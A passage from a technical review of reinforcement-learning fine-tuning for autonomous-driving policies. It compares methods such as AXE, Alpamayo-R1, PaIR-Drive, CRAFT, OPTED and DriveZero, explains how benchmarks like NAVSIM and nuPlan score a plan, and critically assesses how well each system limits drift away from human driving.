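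AXE penalizes departures from the frozen policy with a KL term, weighted at 0.02, that compares the probabilities of the 256 paths that reach the final scoring. Training also stops early if an approximate KL value exceeds 0.045. In PPO, this kind of check usually applies to a single update, so it may not limit the total drift over AXE's 460 updates.

### What the AXE report leaves open

The AXE report gives a useful description of a training method, but no evidence that the method improved the policy or kept it human-like. Neither the main text nor the appendices compare AXE with and without reinforcement learning, or include collision rates, comfort measures or distances from the human path.

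A good result in the competition wouldn't settle this either, because a policy can achieve one without reward training. *Lao Siji* used none and ranked third on the private leaderboard. Its developers started from openpilot, a driver-assistance system already in use on roads, and trained it to correct its own sideways errors, using correct paths computed from a map. The original model and a set of rules still controlled speed. On their development scenes, the policy scored zero on 91 of 433 drives after training on recorded human drives, and on 35 after training on its own errors. Collecting the drives and training took about 36 processor-hours, compared with 276 for AXE's reward stage.

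Lim and colleagues state several limits of their system. The planner has no labels for traffic lights, so it can drive through a red one. Comfort plays no part in choosing a path, so the driving can be less smooth than a human's. The filter misses vehicles behind the car and objects that the front cameras fail to detect. The system cannot perform manoeuvres that are not on the list, such as a tight U-turn.

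Reward training could make the red-light problem worse. Recorded drivers stop at red lights, so the imitation-trained policy may have learned to stop in some scenes. But when the crossing is empty, driving on earns more reward than stopping. The KL penalty is the only term that counters this, and its effect depends on how much the frozen policy already stops at red lights.

### How each system limits drift

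RAD's continued imitation has the best evidence, since reward training without it put the car a third further from the human path. Like BC-SAC's cloning term, it acts only in recorded situations. In other situations, the car can move up to 2 m from the human path or arrive much later than the human without penalty. The imitation updates also cannot fully block a change. If the reward updates push the policy towards harder braking, the result is a compromise that depends on how often each type of update is applied, and RAD's forward jerk suggests that the reward updates had more influence.

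CLEAR restricts the kinds of corrections the reward-trained part can make, but this doesn't ensure that the car stays close to the plan. Shi and colleagues describe the corrections as bounded, but their equations limit the final command instead. If a car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic and the plan sets its speed to zero, a correction of +8 m/s can send it into a gap, as long as 8 m/s is within the permitted range. Restricting the policy to four offsets and a speed rules out some erratic paths, but still lets it decide when to go and how fast. Limiting the size of each correction would restrict this freedom, but would also prevent the policy from fixing seriously wrong plans.

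AXE's list of paths is also a restriction of this kind, and in one respect a stricter one, because every path resembles something people have driven. But a human-like path can still be wrong for the situation. For example, a brisk left turn that is normal on an empty road is dangerous in front of a bus. The policy also replans before finishing a path, so it can join the beginnings of several human-like paths into a drive that no person would produce.

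Training few parameters limits how complicated a change can be, but not how much it affects the driving. *Lao Siji*, for example, trained only about 5% of the parameters, and the final training moved the existing ones among these by 3.9%. Openpilot could not turn at junctions before this training but could afterwards, partly because it also received new inputs for the route.

That leaves the KL penalty as AXE's only direct limit on behaviour, and a weight of 0.02 is low for rewards of around 1. The penalty is also an average, so it can stay small despite rare but important changes. Suppose the new policy agrees with the frozen one in 99 of 100 decisions. In the remaining one, it raises the probability of a risky path, such as the left turn across traffic, from 1% to 90% and scales down the others proportionally. The divergence for that decision is 3.8, but the average over all 100 is 0.038,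 which lowers the reward by less than 0.001 and would not trigger a stop at 0.045. Reporting the largest divergences and the scenes where they occur, along with the mean, would reveal such changes.

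## Rewarding planned paths that are never driven: Alpamayo, PaIR-Drive and CRAFT

RAD and AXE had to render new images for every decision because the policy drove the path it chose. Many teams avoid this rendering by taking one recorded situation, letting the policy propose a path of a few seconds, and scoring that path. The car never drives it, so the policy never receives the images it would have seen along the way. Teams can score dozens of alternative paths from one recording, but every score relies on an assumption about how other road users would have moved.

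Three systems use such scores differently. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) rewards a written explanation together with the path. In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue against fine-tuning the imitation policy at all and instead train a separate network, PaIR-Drive. In *CRAFT*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) supplement the scores with feedback from paths the car did drive.

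### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM is a widely used benchmark for this kind of scoring. According to Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIRL-AD*, it contains 120 hours of real driving, sampled twice a second and filtered to emphasise challenging situations. The policy receives the sensor data up to one moment and returns a path. NAVSIM moves a simulated car along this path among replayed traffic, and then computes

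score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

Each part lies between 0 and 1. NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. These two multiply everything else, so a zero for either makes the whole score zero. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time to avoid a collision, and C measures comfort. Researchers usually report the result out of 100. A second version of the benchmark adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and measures comfort more strictly.

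Zheng and colleagues call these closed-loop measures, but the policy makes only one decision per situation and never has to recover from its own errors, so the score cannot reveal covariate shift. The score is still better than measuring distance to the human path, because it distinguishes a harmless deviation from a crash.

The recorded human drivers average 94.7 on the standard test set and lose nearly all their points on progress, where they score 87.4. A planner can therefore outscore them just by covering more ground in the same few seconds, and the formula doesn't reward it for driving as they did.

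### Learning from a group of plans

GRPO, which several of the traffic models used, turns such scores into training signals by comparing plans for the same situation. The advantage of a plan is

(its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

GRPO usually keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update and adds a KL penalty, but it uses the group's average reward in place of PPO's separate estimator of the expected return.

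In an invented example, a van blocks half the lane and the policy samples four plans. All four stay within the drivable area and would give a comfortable ride.

| Plan | NC | EP | TTC | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | +0.37 |
| Pass it slowly | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.92 | +1.12 |
| Pass it fast and close | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.58 | +0.12 |
| Drive into it | 0 | – | – | 0 | −1.61 |

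The average is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.34. The slow pass gets the strongest encouragement, but the fast, close pass also gets a little because the crash lowers the average. If the policy had sampled a second slow pass instead of the crash, the average would have been 0.77 and the fast pass would have had an advantage of −1.26. So what the policy learns about a plan depends on the other plans in its group.

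Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. Four good plans that score 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.92 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, which push the policy almost as hard as the crash did. If all four plans get the same score, the policy learns nothing, even if all four end in a crash.

### Alpamayo-R1: imitating explanations and paths

Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model. It takes camera images and the car's recent movement as input, then generates a short explanation of what the car should do and why, followed by a path for about the next six seconds.

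Its supervised training has two main steps. The model first learns to predict recorded driving. NVIDIA has 80,000 hours from 25 countries for training and testing. The model represents a path as 128 tokens, an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 time steps. It then trains on 700,000 clips that also have explanations, for example that the car is slowing because of a stop sign and crossing traffic. People checked roughly a tenth of these explanations, and large models such as GPT-5 generated the rest. Each explanation has to rest on causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, so that the model does not learn to justify an action by something that happened later. The objective is behaviour cloning extended to text. Training maximises

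average over recorded clips of log π(explanation, path | observations).

When the car drives, a separate decoder produces the path by refining random noise in a few steps, using the explanation and the model's internal features. This is much faster than generating 128 tokens one at a time.

NVIDIA found that a model trained this way could overlook construction barriers or generate a path that contradicted its own explanation. In one example, the car stops at a junction and then continues in the explanation, but stays stopped in the path.

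### The reward stage

NVIDIA addressed these faults with three rewards:

- **Reasoning.** A large reasoning model compares the explanation with the reference explanation for the clip and grades it from 0 to 5.
- **Consistency.** A program converts the path into simple actions, such as braking gently or steering left. The reward is 1 if these match the explanation in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.
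- **Path quality.** The model loses reward for distance from the human path, for jerk, and for a path that hits an obstacle.

The model generates several explanation-and-path pairs for each clip. In NVIDIA's variant of GRPO, pair i gets the weight

exp(β × rᵢ) / sum of exp(β × r) over the group,

where r is the reward. The published formula first subtracts the group's average from each reward, but this cancels out. Training then makes each pair more probable in proportion to its weight. With β = 5, the four plans for the van would get weights of 0.19, 0.67, 0.13 and 0.01. The model in effect imitates its own better attempts, while a KL penalty keeps it near the supervised model.

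NVIDIA tested combinations of the rewards on a version with half a billion parameters. The figures below are for the most likely of six outputs. A path counts as a close encounter if it comes too near another road user.

| Training | ADE (m) | Explanation grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
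| With reasoning and consistency | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With all three | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

With the reasoning reward alone, the explanations improved, but the paths followed them less often and moved further from the human's. Adding the consistency reward reversed both changes in the paths. This reward has no term for the human path, so the drop in ADE probably comes from combining it with the reasoning reward, which favours explanations that describe what the human did. The consistency reward then favours paths that carry out those explanations. Adding the third reward cut close encounters by two fifths and left the other measures almost unchanged.

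This stage made the planned paths both safer and closer to the human's, whereas RAD's reward training moved the car 8% further from the human path on average. However, the grades and consistency scores come from the same methods that supplied the rewards, so they were likely to rise. NVIDIA does not report the reward-trained model's minADE, which would help show whether its six outputs had become more alike. It also describes this table's test data as the full set of explained clips, some of which it trained on, but states elsewhere that all its test data come from separate regions.

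### Which gains came from rewards?

The best-known results for Alpamayo-R1 include a 35% reduction in driving off the road and a 25% reduction in close encounters, both in closed-loop tests in AlpaSim. These results come from comparing two supervised models, one trained with explanations and one without. The reward stage contributed neither to these results nor to the 12% improvement in path accuracy on difficult scenes, where minADE fell from 0.994 m to 0.868 m.

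The closed-loop gains, measured in 75 scenarios with replayed traffic, are also uncertain. The off-road rate fell from 17% to 11%, or from about 13 scenarios to 8. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scenario, with a spread of two to three percentage points. When NVIDIA counted only close encounters that were the car's fault, the distance between incidents barely changed, from 0.86 km without explanations to 0.87 km with them.

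*Alpamayo-R1* does not compare the model's closed-loop driving before and after the reward stage. NVIDIA drove a test car with the model in city traffic without human intervention, but this demonstration does not isolate the effect of the reward stage either. There is therefore good evidence that the reward stage improves plans from recorded situations, but none yet that it improves driving when the car's earlier decisions affect the situations it faces next.

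### PaIR-Drive: a separate network for the reward

Alpamayo-R1 trains the same network first with imitation and then with reward. Lian and colleagues argue that this sequence causes policy drift, that it can leave the policy worse than it was after imitation, and that the imitation policy limits what the reward can achieve. They also object to alternating the two, as RAD does, because the objectives may still pull the same parameters in opposite directions.

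PaIR-Drive trains two branches in parallel. The imitation branch maps camera and lidar data to a path and learns to minimise its distance from the human path. The reward branch receives the same sensor data but starts from the human path and learns to change it. At each step, it predicts offsets for different intentions, such as moving left or slowing down, which produces a tree of alternative paths. NAVSIM scores a group of 15 of these paths, and GRPO uses the scores to update the reward branch.

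When the car drives itself, no human path is available, so the imitation branch's path takes its place, and a learned scorer selects the best of the modified paths. The branches therefore train in parallel but run one after the other, and the reward branch corrects an existing plan, much as CLEAR does. The reward branch didn't train with any particular imitation policy, so Lian and colleagues could attach it to two different ones, Transfuser and DiffusionDrive, without retraining.

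The KL penalty on the reward branch compares it only with its own previous version, so the branch has no anchor in the usual sense. The only lasting restraint is a limit on the size of the offsets for each intention.

### Is there a ceiling on sequential fine-tuning?

Lian and colleagues trained Transfuser both ways, which provides the most direct evidence. The component scores below come from the second version of NAVSIM.

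| Measure | Imitation | Imitation, then GRPO | PaIR-Drive | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, version 1 | 84.0 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 94.7 |
| Overall, version 2 | 79.7 | 83.8 | 86.6 | 90.3 |
| No at-fault collision | 97.2 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Drivable area | 91.8 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| Progress | 87.6 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| History comfort | 98.4 | 98.3 | 94.3 | 98.1 |
| Extended comfort | 87.7 | 89.3 | 74.2 | 90.1 |

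PaIR-Drive has the better overall scores and the safer plans, but the comfort scores are evidence against the claim about drift. Sequential fine-tuning left both comfort scores close to those of human drivers, whereas PaIR-Drive lowered extended comfort by 13.5 points. Lian and colleagues do not report the distance from the human path, so comfort is the closest proxy for drift in their results.

Their results also include no system that scored lower after fine-tuning than after imitation alone. Transfuser gained 3.9 points on version 1, and the three other sequentially trained systems in their comparison gained between 1.2 and 11.6. Such drops do happen elsewhere, as when CLEAR scored below its imitation policy after too little reward training.

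The claim about a ceiling rests on a gap of 1.8 points (87.9 against 89.7), and the comparison may not have been fair. Lian and colleagues list PaIR-Drive's group size, update limit and learning rate, but describe no tuning of the sequential version. They also tested a variant that predicts whole paths without the tree. It scored 87.9 on version 1 and 83.8 on version 2, the same as the sequential version, which suggests that they are the same model. If so, the models compared differ in how they propose paths as well as in how they were trained. A variant that predicts offsets without the tree scored 88.8 on version 1 but only 81.6 on version 2, so offsets alone did not clearly help.

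Part of the gain also comes from the learned scorer. In a test with DiffusionDrive on version 2, adding only the scorer raised the result from 84.3 to 87.0, and the complete system reached 89.6. The 89.6 result and the highest figures in the paper used best-of-six selection, so they are not comparable with single-plan results.

PaIR-Drive's results also depend on its imitation policy. On version 1 it scored 89.7 with Transfuser, a gain of 5.7 points, and 91.2 with the stronger DiffusionDrive, a gain of 3.1. Lian and colleagues suggest that a good imitation policy leaves less room for improvement. This would also explain much of what they call a ceiling in sequential training.

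A narrower version of the claim is more plausible, because GRPO can only reinforce plans the policy proposes. Increasing PaIR-Drive's group from 5 to 15 paths raised its best-of-six score from 89.1 to 93.3, so the number of proposed paths matters. A sequentially trained policy could also use a better method of proposing paths.

The team also tested whether the reward branch could correct human driving. Given the recorded human paths, it raised the version 1 score from 94.7 to 95.5, mainly by increasing progress. In the drives that Lian and colleagues classed as bad under version 1, the humans had no at-fault collisions and never left the road. They scored badly because they made little progress, perhaps for good reason in some cases. The corrections were more substantial on version 2, where traffic-light compliance in the bad drives rose from 70.4 to 77.5 and lane keeping from 46.2 to 66.5,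 although extended comfort fell from 56.6 to 49.3.

Zheng and colleagues report the clearest failure of sequential training, in which reward training follows imitation. On nuScenes, their imitation policy's plans were on average 0.66 m from the human path and collided in 0.22% of cases. After reward training, the distance was 4.22 m and the collision rate 4.32%. These results were nearly as bad as those of reward training from scratch, so the policy had lost most of what it learned from people. They attribute the failure to a simple reward, a basic algorithm and errors in the learned model that predicted future situations. It shows that a weak reward is dangerous without an effective anchor, but not that sequential training fails in general. CoIRL-AD instead trains an imitation policy and a reward policy side by side, compares their rewards at intervals, and either moves the lower-scoring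 policy's parameters towards the other's or replaces them. This gave a distance of 0.65 m and a collision rate of 0.20%, a very small improvement over imitation.

### CRAFT: adding feedback from driven paths

Chen and colleagues keep sequential fine-tuning and try to make the scores more accurate. They work in CARLA, where they can drive a path and score undriven alternatives in a simpler simulation, in which other vehicles continue their current actions briefly and then slow down. A crossing car may therefore brake in the simpler simulation but keep going in CARLA, so pulling out in front of it can wrongly look safe. GRPO would keep reinforcing this mistake, however many plans it scored.

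The method starts from an identity:

A(s, τ) = Φ(s, τ) + Δ(s, τ).

A is the advantage that path τ would have in situation s if it were driven in CARLA. Φ is the simpler simulation's estimate of A, and Δ is the error in that estimate, A − Φ. Policy-gradient training follows the average of ∇log π(τ | s) × A, so its update splits exactly into a part with Φ and a part with Δ. The simpler simulation can compute the Φ part for every candidate in every situation, so driven paths are needed only for the Δ part.

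The correction is also less noisy than the full advantage if the two simulations agree well enough, meaning that the covariance of A and Φ exceeds half the variance of Φ. If A and Φ have equal variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

Training repeats these steps:

1. The policy scores a set of candidate paths, samples one and drives it in CARLA. This continues until the team has 2,048 decisions.
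2. The simpler simulation runs every candidate from each visited situation for two seconds. It rewards progress and penalises collisions, leaving the road or route, and traffic violations.
3. The team converts these results into group advantages, as in GRPO, but never divides by a standard deviation below 5. This prevents trivial differences from producing large updates.
4. For the driven path, CARLA reports only violations. A collision costs 5 and running a red light 2. The program discounts these penalties back to earlier decisions and divides them by 8.
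5. One update combines both signals with two KL penalties.

The quantity to maximise is

average of Σ π(τ | s) × Φ(s, τ) + 0.5 × (term for driven paths) − 0.5 × KL(π ‖ π_T) − 0.1 × KL(π_T ‖ π).

Here Φ is the group advantage from step 3, and the sum covers all candidates, including those the policy did not sample. When a collision occurs, the decision at that step gets an advantage of −0.63, and the decision five steps earlier gets −0.20. The term for driven paths uses PPO's limit and a second limit that stops a single crash from dominating the batch.

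CRAFT's training rule departs from the identity. A true correction would subtract the estimate from what happened, so a collision that the simpler simulation had already predicted would add little, but CRAFT penalises it again in full. The result about noise therefore does not apply directly to the rule Chen and colleagues used, and the second signal is better understood as an extra penalty for violations in CARLA. This signal is never positive, so it discourages what the car did without indicating a better option, which has to come from the scores of the undriven paths.

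The anchor π_T changes during training, unlike the frozen reference policies in AXE and Alpamayo-R1. It starts as a copy of the imitation policy and moves 1% of the way towards the current policy after each round. The original parameters make up 37% of it after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. The KL penalties therefore slow the current policy's drift from the imitation policy but don't limit how far it can eventually go.

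### CRAFT's results

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three policies and tested them on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, the benchmark used for CLEAR. Each entry gives the driving score, then the share of routes completed successfully.

| Policy | Before | PPO | GRPO | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 73.5 / 53.6% | 73.6 / 53.2% | 75.3 / 55.9% | 75.8 / 56.4% |
| MindDrive | 62.6 / 40.5% | 64.6 / 42.7% | 65.1 / 43.2% | 67.5 / 46.4% |
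| SparseDriveV2 | 66.4 / 45.5% | 67.4 / 49.1% | 68.4 / 48.2% | 71.1 / 50.5% |

CRAFT came first in every row, but its lead over GRPO is only one route for HiP-AD, seven for MindDrive and five for SparseDriveV2. The team trained and tested each combination once. When they repeated the test with other policies, the success rate typically varied by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, or one to two routes. The lead for HiP-AD is within this variation and the other two are larger, but the repeated tests don't include differences between training runs.

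When CRAFT's parts were added to SparseDriveV2 one at a time, the KL penalties alone changed the driving score by less than 0.1. Rewarding alternative paths that were never driven then added 1.9 points, and feedback from driven paths added another 2.7. With more fine-tuning data, CRAFT continued to improve while GRPO eventually got worse, as would be expected if GRPO was learning the errors of the simpler simulation.

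These scores are not comparable with CLEAR's because Chen and colleagues changed the test. For example, a collision now ends the drive, and time limits are shorter. The changes more than doubled the speed of training. They also lowered one strong planner's score from 92.4 to 84.6, while the order of weaker camera-based policies stayed broadly the same.

The reward changed only how each policy chose among its existing options. SparseDriveV2 has a fixed list of 512 paths, HiP-AD generates 48 candidates, and in MindDrive fine-tuning affected only the choice of speed. This does limit what fine-tuning can achieve, because no reward can make a policy select a path that isn't among its options. The three policies also ranked in the same order after fine-tuning as before. Neither this limit nor the unchanged ranking shows that a policy trained more fully would be limited in the same way.

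Emergency braking improved for all three policies, and in one pedestrian scene SparseDriveV2 braked instead of accelerating into a left turn. Merging scores fell for two of them, from 46.3% to 40.0% for HiP-AD. Chen and colleagues report neither comfort nor distance from demonstrated driving, so it is unknown whether the extra safety made the driving less comfortable or less like the demonstrations.

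Chen and colleagues used Bench2Drive for both fine-tuning and the main test without explaining how the routes differ, so the tests on other route sets are more informative. A policy fine-tuned on Bench2Drive gained 2.2 points on longest6 v2, which has long routes, but did not complete more of them successfully. Fine-tuning on a different set of scenarios raised the Bench2Drive score by 0.6 points, compared with 4.7 after fine-tuning on Bench2Drive, and route completion fell slightly. Chen and colleagues interpret the weak route completion as a sign that the policy drives more cautiously in unfamiliar scenes.

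## Learning from a reward-trained teacher: OPTED and DriveZero

The systems in the last two sections apply the reward directly to a policy that works from camera images, so every action the policy tries requires either new images or an assumption about what would have happened. OPTED, by Da Col and colleagues, and *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, avoid this by using two policies. Reinforcement learning trains the first, a teacher that receives exact positions and a map, so its simulator doesn't have to render images. The second, a student that works from camera images, then learns to copy the teacher, a step called distillation.

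The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits the 2019 system *Learning by Cheating* with making this approach influential. Roach later used a teacher trained by reinforcement learning in CARLA. OPTED applies the idea to students that have already learned from human recordings, while DriveZero's planner never copies a human path.

### DAgger, step by step

OPTED is a form of DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues proposed as a remedy for covariate shift. DAgger works as follows:

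1. The expert drives, and the policy learns to copy the expert's actions.
2. The policy drives. The expert can take over for a share of the steps, which shrinks from round to round, because an early policy makes many mistakes and reaches situations that a better one would never meet.
3. The expert labels every situation from these drives with the action it would have taken.
4. A new policy trains on these labels together with all the earlier ones.
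5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the developers keep the version that performs best in validation.

Letting the expert drive only in the first round often worked best in practice. In one of the original tests, a policy learned from a human expert's labels how to steer in a racing game.

Da Col and colleagues replace the human expert with a teacher trained by PPO. Their student begins at step 2 because it has already learned from human recordings. In each round, it drives 32 scenes without the teacher's help in AlpaSim, the simulator that AXE used. The student then trains on only the 512 most recent drives, so the data reflect its current mistakes.

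### How OPTED's teacher labels a situation

The teacher learned to drive in PufferDrive, a simulator that represents traffic as boxes on a map. Its reward at each step is

lane × progress + goal bonus − collision penalty − off-road penalty.

Progress is the newly covered share of the route. Lane is 1 if the car is close to a lane centre and roughly aligned with it, and 0 otherwise. The penalties don't end the episode, so the teacher also learns to recover after leaving the road. It has to do this well to label the student's mistakes.

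To label a situation, a program copies it into PufferDrive and lets the teacher drive on from there among replayed traffic. The teacher's next few positions become the student's target. For a student that outputs a path, training minimises

sum over k of αₖ × |wₖ − wₖ*|,

where wₖ is a point on the student's path and wₖ* is the matching point on the teacher's. The weights αₖ emphasise the points that the car's controller uses. This objective has no KL penalty to keep the student near its imitation-trained version. The only safeguards are that part of the network stays frozen and that training lasts for just two passes through the 1,669 training scenes.

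This method needs less rendering because the teacher has already searched for better actions in a simulator without images. OPTED's student gets a complete plan to copy in every situation it reaches. If the student were trained on reward instead, the reward would measure only how well each drive went, so the student would have to try other actions to find better ones, and each attempt would require new images.

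On eight H100 processors, one round with the larger of two students takes 524 seconds of driving in AlpaSim, 13.5 seconds of labelling and 6 seconds of training. Fine-tuning takes 17 hours in total. The teacher took about 30 hours to train on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and it can label situations for any number of students.

### OPTED before and after

Da Col and colleagues fine-tuned two camera-based policies, LTFv6 (a version of Transfuser) and VaVAM (which builds on a model trained to predict video). They tested both on 441 held-out scenes using the AlpaSim competition's scene score. Infractions here are at-fault collisions and departures from the road. ADE is the average distance between the planned path and the human's over three seconds.

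| Policy | Scene score (%) | Km per infraction | At-fault collisions | ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFv6, original | 26.5 | 0.23 | 10.2% | 4.34 |
| + behaviour cloning | 12.8 | 0.24 | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| + RoaD-recovery | 32.9 | 0.42 | 17.1% | 0.75 |
| + OPTED | 41.8 | 0.43 | 23.4% | 1.67 |
| VaVAM, original | 3.9 | 0.08 | 18.6% | 6.78 |
| + behaviour cloning | 25.2 | 0.18 | 12.8% | 4.43 |
| + RoaD-recovery | 30.7 | 0.22 | 11.0% | 4.92 |
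| + OPTED | 37.1 | 0.25 | 13.5% | 6.20 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 55.2 | 0.92 | 4.8% | 0.57 |

OPTED produced the highest scene score for both students. But behaviour cloning on the same rendered scenes accounts for almost two thirds of VaVAM's improvement, so much of that gain came from adapting to the new images and roads.

Fine-tuning LTFv6 more than doubled the share of scenes with an at-fault collision. Da Col and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned policy drives further before its first failure, and that the distance between collisions stayed about the same. The original policy left the road almost twice as often, and nothing after that point in a drive is counted.

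RoaD-recovery is a supervised method related to CAT-K. The student drives, and whenever its plan strays more than 3 m from the recorded human path, the program guides it back. With LTFv6, it achieved nearly the same distance per infraction as OPTED, had fewer collisions, and produced plans much closer to the human's. OPTED's clear advantage is in the scene score, which also counts progress and departures from the route corridor. The full RoaD method might have done better, but it needs a policy that proposes several plans, and these students produce only one.

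Both students planned closer to the human path (lower ADE) after OPTED than before it, but the original policies had never trained on these scenes. LTFv6's plans were nearly three times as far from the human path after OPTED as after cloning on the same scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 had the highest scene score and the lowest ADE, so driving well in this test doesn't require planning differently from people. However, it is far larger than the two students and takes almost a second to produce a plan.

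On the competition's private scenes, OPTED raised VaVAM's score from 6.7 to 35.8, a gain similar to that on the public scenes. LTFv6's score rose only 7.1 points, from 25.1 to 32.2, less than half its gain on the public scenes.

The controller also affected the results. VaVAM doesn't receive the car's speed, so on fast roads it can plan positions that would require impossibly hard braking, and AlpaSim's default controller then swerves. Limiting the combined braking and cornering force raised the fine-tuned policy's score from 37.1 to 50.6 without further training. This 13.5-point gain is larger than OPTED's 11.9-point gain over cloning.

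### Comparison with direct reinforcement learning

Direct reinforcement learning on rendered images would have taken too much compute to run to completion, so Da Col and colleagues compared it with OPTED on policies that receive positions and a map. They used 10,000 test scenes from Waymo's public data. The last two columns give the distance between the policy's distribution of jerk values and the human drivers', so lower is more human-like.

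| Policy | Scene score (%) | Km per infraction | Forward jerk distance | Sideways jerk distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 93.3 | 3.17 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Action student, cloned | 68.2 | 0.25 | 3.77 | 0.91 |
| + direct reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 3.47 | 1.89 | 3.26 |
| + OPTED | 93.0 | 2.86 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Waypoint student, cloned | 73.8 | 0.43 | 4.29 | 0.10 |
| + OPTED | 87.8 | 1.33 | 5.02 | 0.70 |

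OPTED reached 95% of the teacher's scene score after 6,800 drives, while direct reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million. OPTED moves most of the driving into a simulator where each drive takes little compute, but it doesn't reduce the total, because the teacher had already used 22 million drives. Given enough drives, direct reinforcement learning produced a safer policy than OPTED, one that drove 21% farther between infractions.

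No test with rendered images has yet shown a thousandfold reduction like this. Two passes through OPTED's training scenes involve at most about 670,000 decisions, not far below the 940,000 that AXE used for direct reinforcement learning in the same simulator. AXE's report has no before-and-after results, so we can't tell which method made better use of its images.

The claim that OPTED stays closer to human driving holds for the action student, which outputs steering and acceleration. Its forward and sideways jerk were both closer to the human distribution than the directly trained policy's, although its sideways jerk was less human-like than before fine-tuning. For the waypoint student, which outputs a path, both kinds of jerk moved away from the human distribution. This result is more relevant to the camera-based policies, because LTFv6 and VaVAM also output paths, but there is no directly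 trained waypoint policy to compare it with.

The teacher's driving style matters because the student copies it. An alternative teacher had a memory and received its positive reward only for reaching the goal. It had a higher scene score than the chosen teacher (97.4 versus 93.3), but its student drove only 1.75 km between infractions and had a forward jerk distance of 19.2. Da Col and colleagues think the memory was part of the problem. When the program places such a teacher in one of the student's situations, the teacher lacks the history its decisions normally depend on.

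### DriveZero's teacher

DriveZero's teacher, DriveRL, is trained from random parameters without imitation. It receives the positions of up to 96 road users, the map, the traffic lights and two goal points, and controls how quickly the car's acceleration and steering angle change. Each simulated world starts from one of 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes. Xiaomi ran 196,608 worlds at once on 96 processors for about 21 hours, for a total of roughly 52 billion steps, or 330 years of driving.

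In half of the worlds, the other road users move as recorded. In the rest, most vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians still move as recorded. A few vehicles ahead of the car also brake hard at random, which recorded drivers rarely do.

Road users who enter the recording later appear only if the car is within 5 m of where the human driver was at that moment. This prevents vehicles from appearing on top of the car, but a policy that pulls ahead of the human driver or falls behind may train on emptier roads than the real ones.

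PPO trains the teacher with the reward

h + g + (q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆) / 110.

The term h is a penalty of 1 for a collision or about 2 for leaving the road. Either event ends the drive and cancels the other terms for that step. The term g is a single bonus of 0.5 for coming within 1.5 m of a goal. The six q values, each between 0 and 1, measure lane crossing, position in the lane, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. The reward multiplies them, so a car that scores 0.5 on one and 1 on the others earns half the maximum for this term. Over the 110 steps of a drive, perfect driving earns a total of 1 from this term before discounting.

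When DriveRL drives, an optional search checks its preferred action against 63 alternatives sampled from the policy. For each one, the program simulates five steps, with other road users continuing their current motion, and calculates

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V.

Here r is the training reward and V is the critic's estimate of the return after the fifth step. An alternative replaces the preferred action only if its result is at least 0.03 higher, because both the short simulation and the critic can be wrong. The search raised the average nuPlan score from 93.01 to 93.57.

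### Distillation without driving

The student, DriveZero, never drives during training. For each recorded camera frame, the teacher starts from the recorded situation and drives for four seconds, which gives the student a path to copy. The student proposes 64 paths, and training moves only the closest one toward the teacher's path. This lets different proposals specialise in different manoeuvres. A separate part of the network learns to predict each proposal's NAVSIM score, and the student follows the path with the highest predicted score.

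This needs no rendering, but the student trains only on frames from the human driver's path. Unlike OPTED's student, it doesn't practice correcting its own mistakes, although its teacher did. HUGSIM, a closed-loop test in reconstructed streets, offers some evidence of how much this matters. DriveZero scored 39.4 there, and 46.6 with additional simulated training scenes. DrivoR-Scale, a planner trained on human paths and the same additional data, scored 38.1, but its network also differs from DriveZero's. Even with the additional scenes, DriveZero completed only 54.5% of the route on average.

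*DriveZero* also compares human and teacher paths as training targets for the same network. On NAVSIM, the student scored 93.9 with human paths and 93.6 with the teacher's. The teacher helped only when Xiaomi also trained the student on the teacher's paths for changed goals, such as a different route from the same situation, which raised the score to 94.4. The advantage over human data therefore came from having more examples per scene, since the teacher can generate paths for routes the human didn't take.

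### nuPlan's closed-loop score

A nuPlan test scene lasts 15 seconds, and the planner makes a new decision ten times a second. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give the formula as

score = NC × DAC × DDC × MP × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 4 × SC + 2 × C) / 16.

The first four parts can cancel the whole score:

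- **NC** is 0 after an at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 after hitting an object such as a traffic cone.
- **DAC** is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- **DDC** is 0.5 if the car drives more than 2 m against the traffic within a second, and 0 beyond 6 m.
- **MP** is 0 if the car covers less than 20% of the human's distance.

The other parts form a weighted average. TTC is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.95 seconds from a collision at current speeds and headings. EP is the distance covered as a share of the human's, capped at 1. SC measures compliance with the speed limit, and C is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within fixed limits. Researchers usually multiply the average over all scenes by 100.

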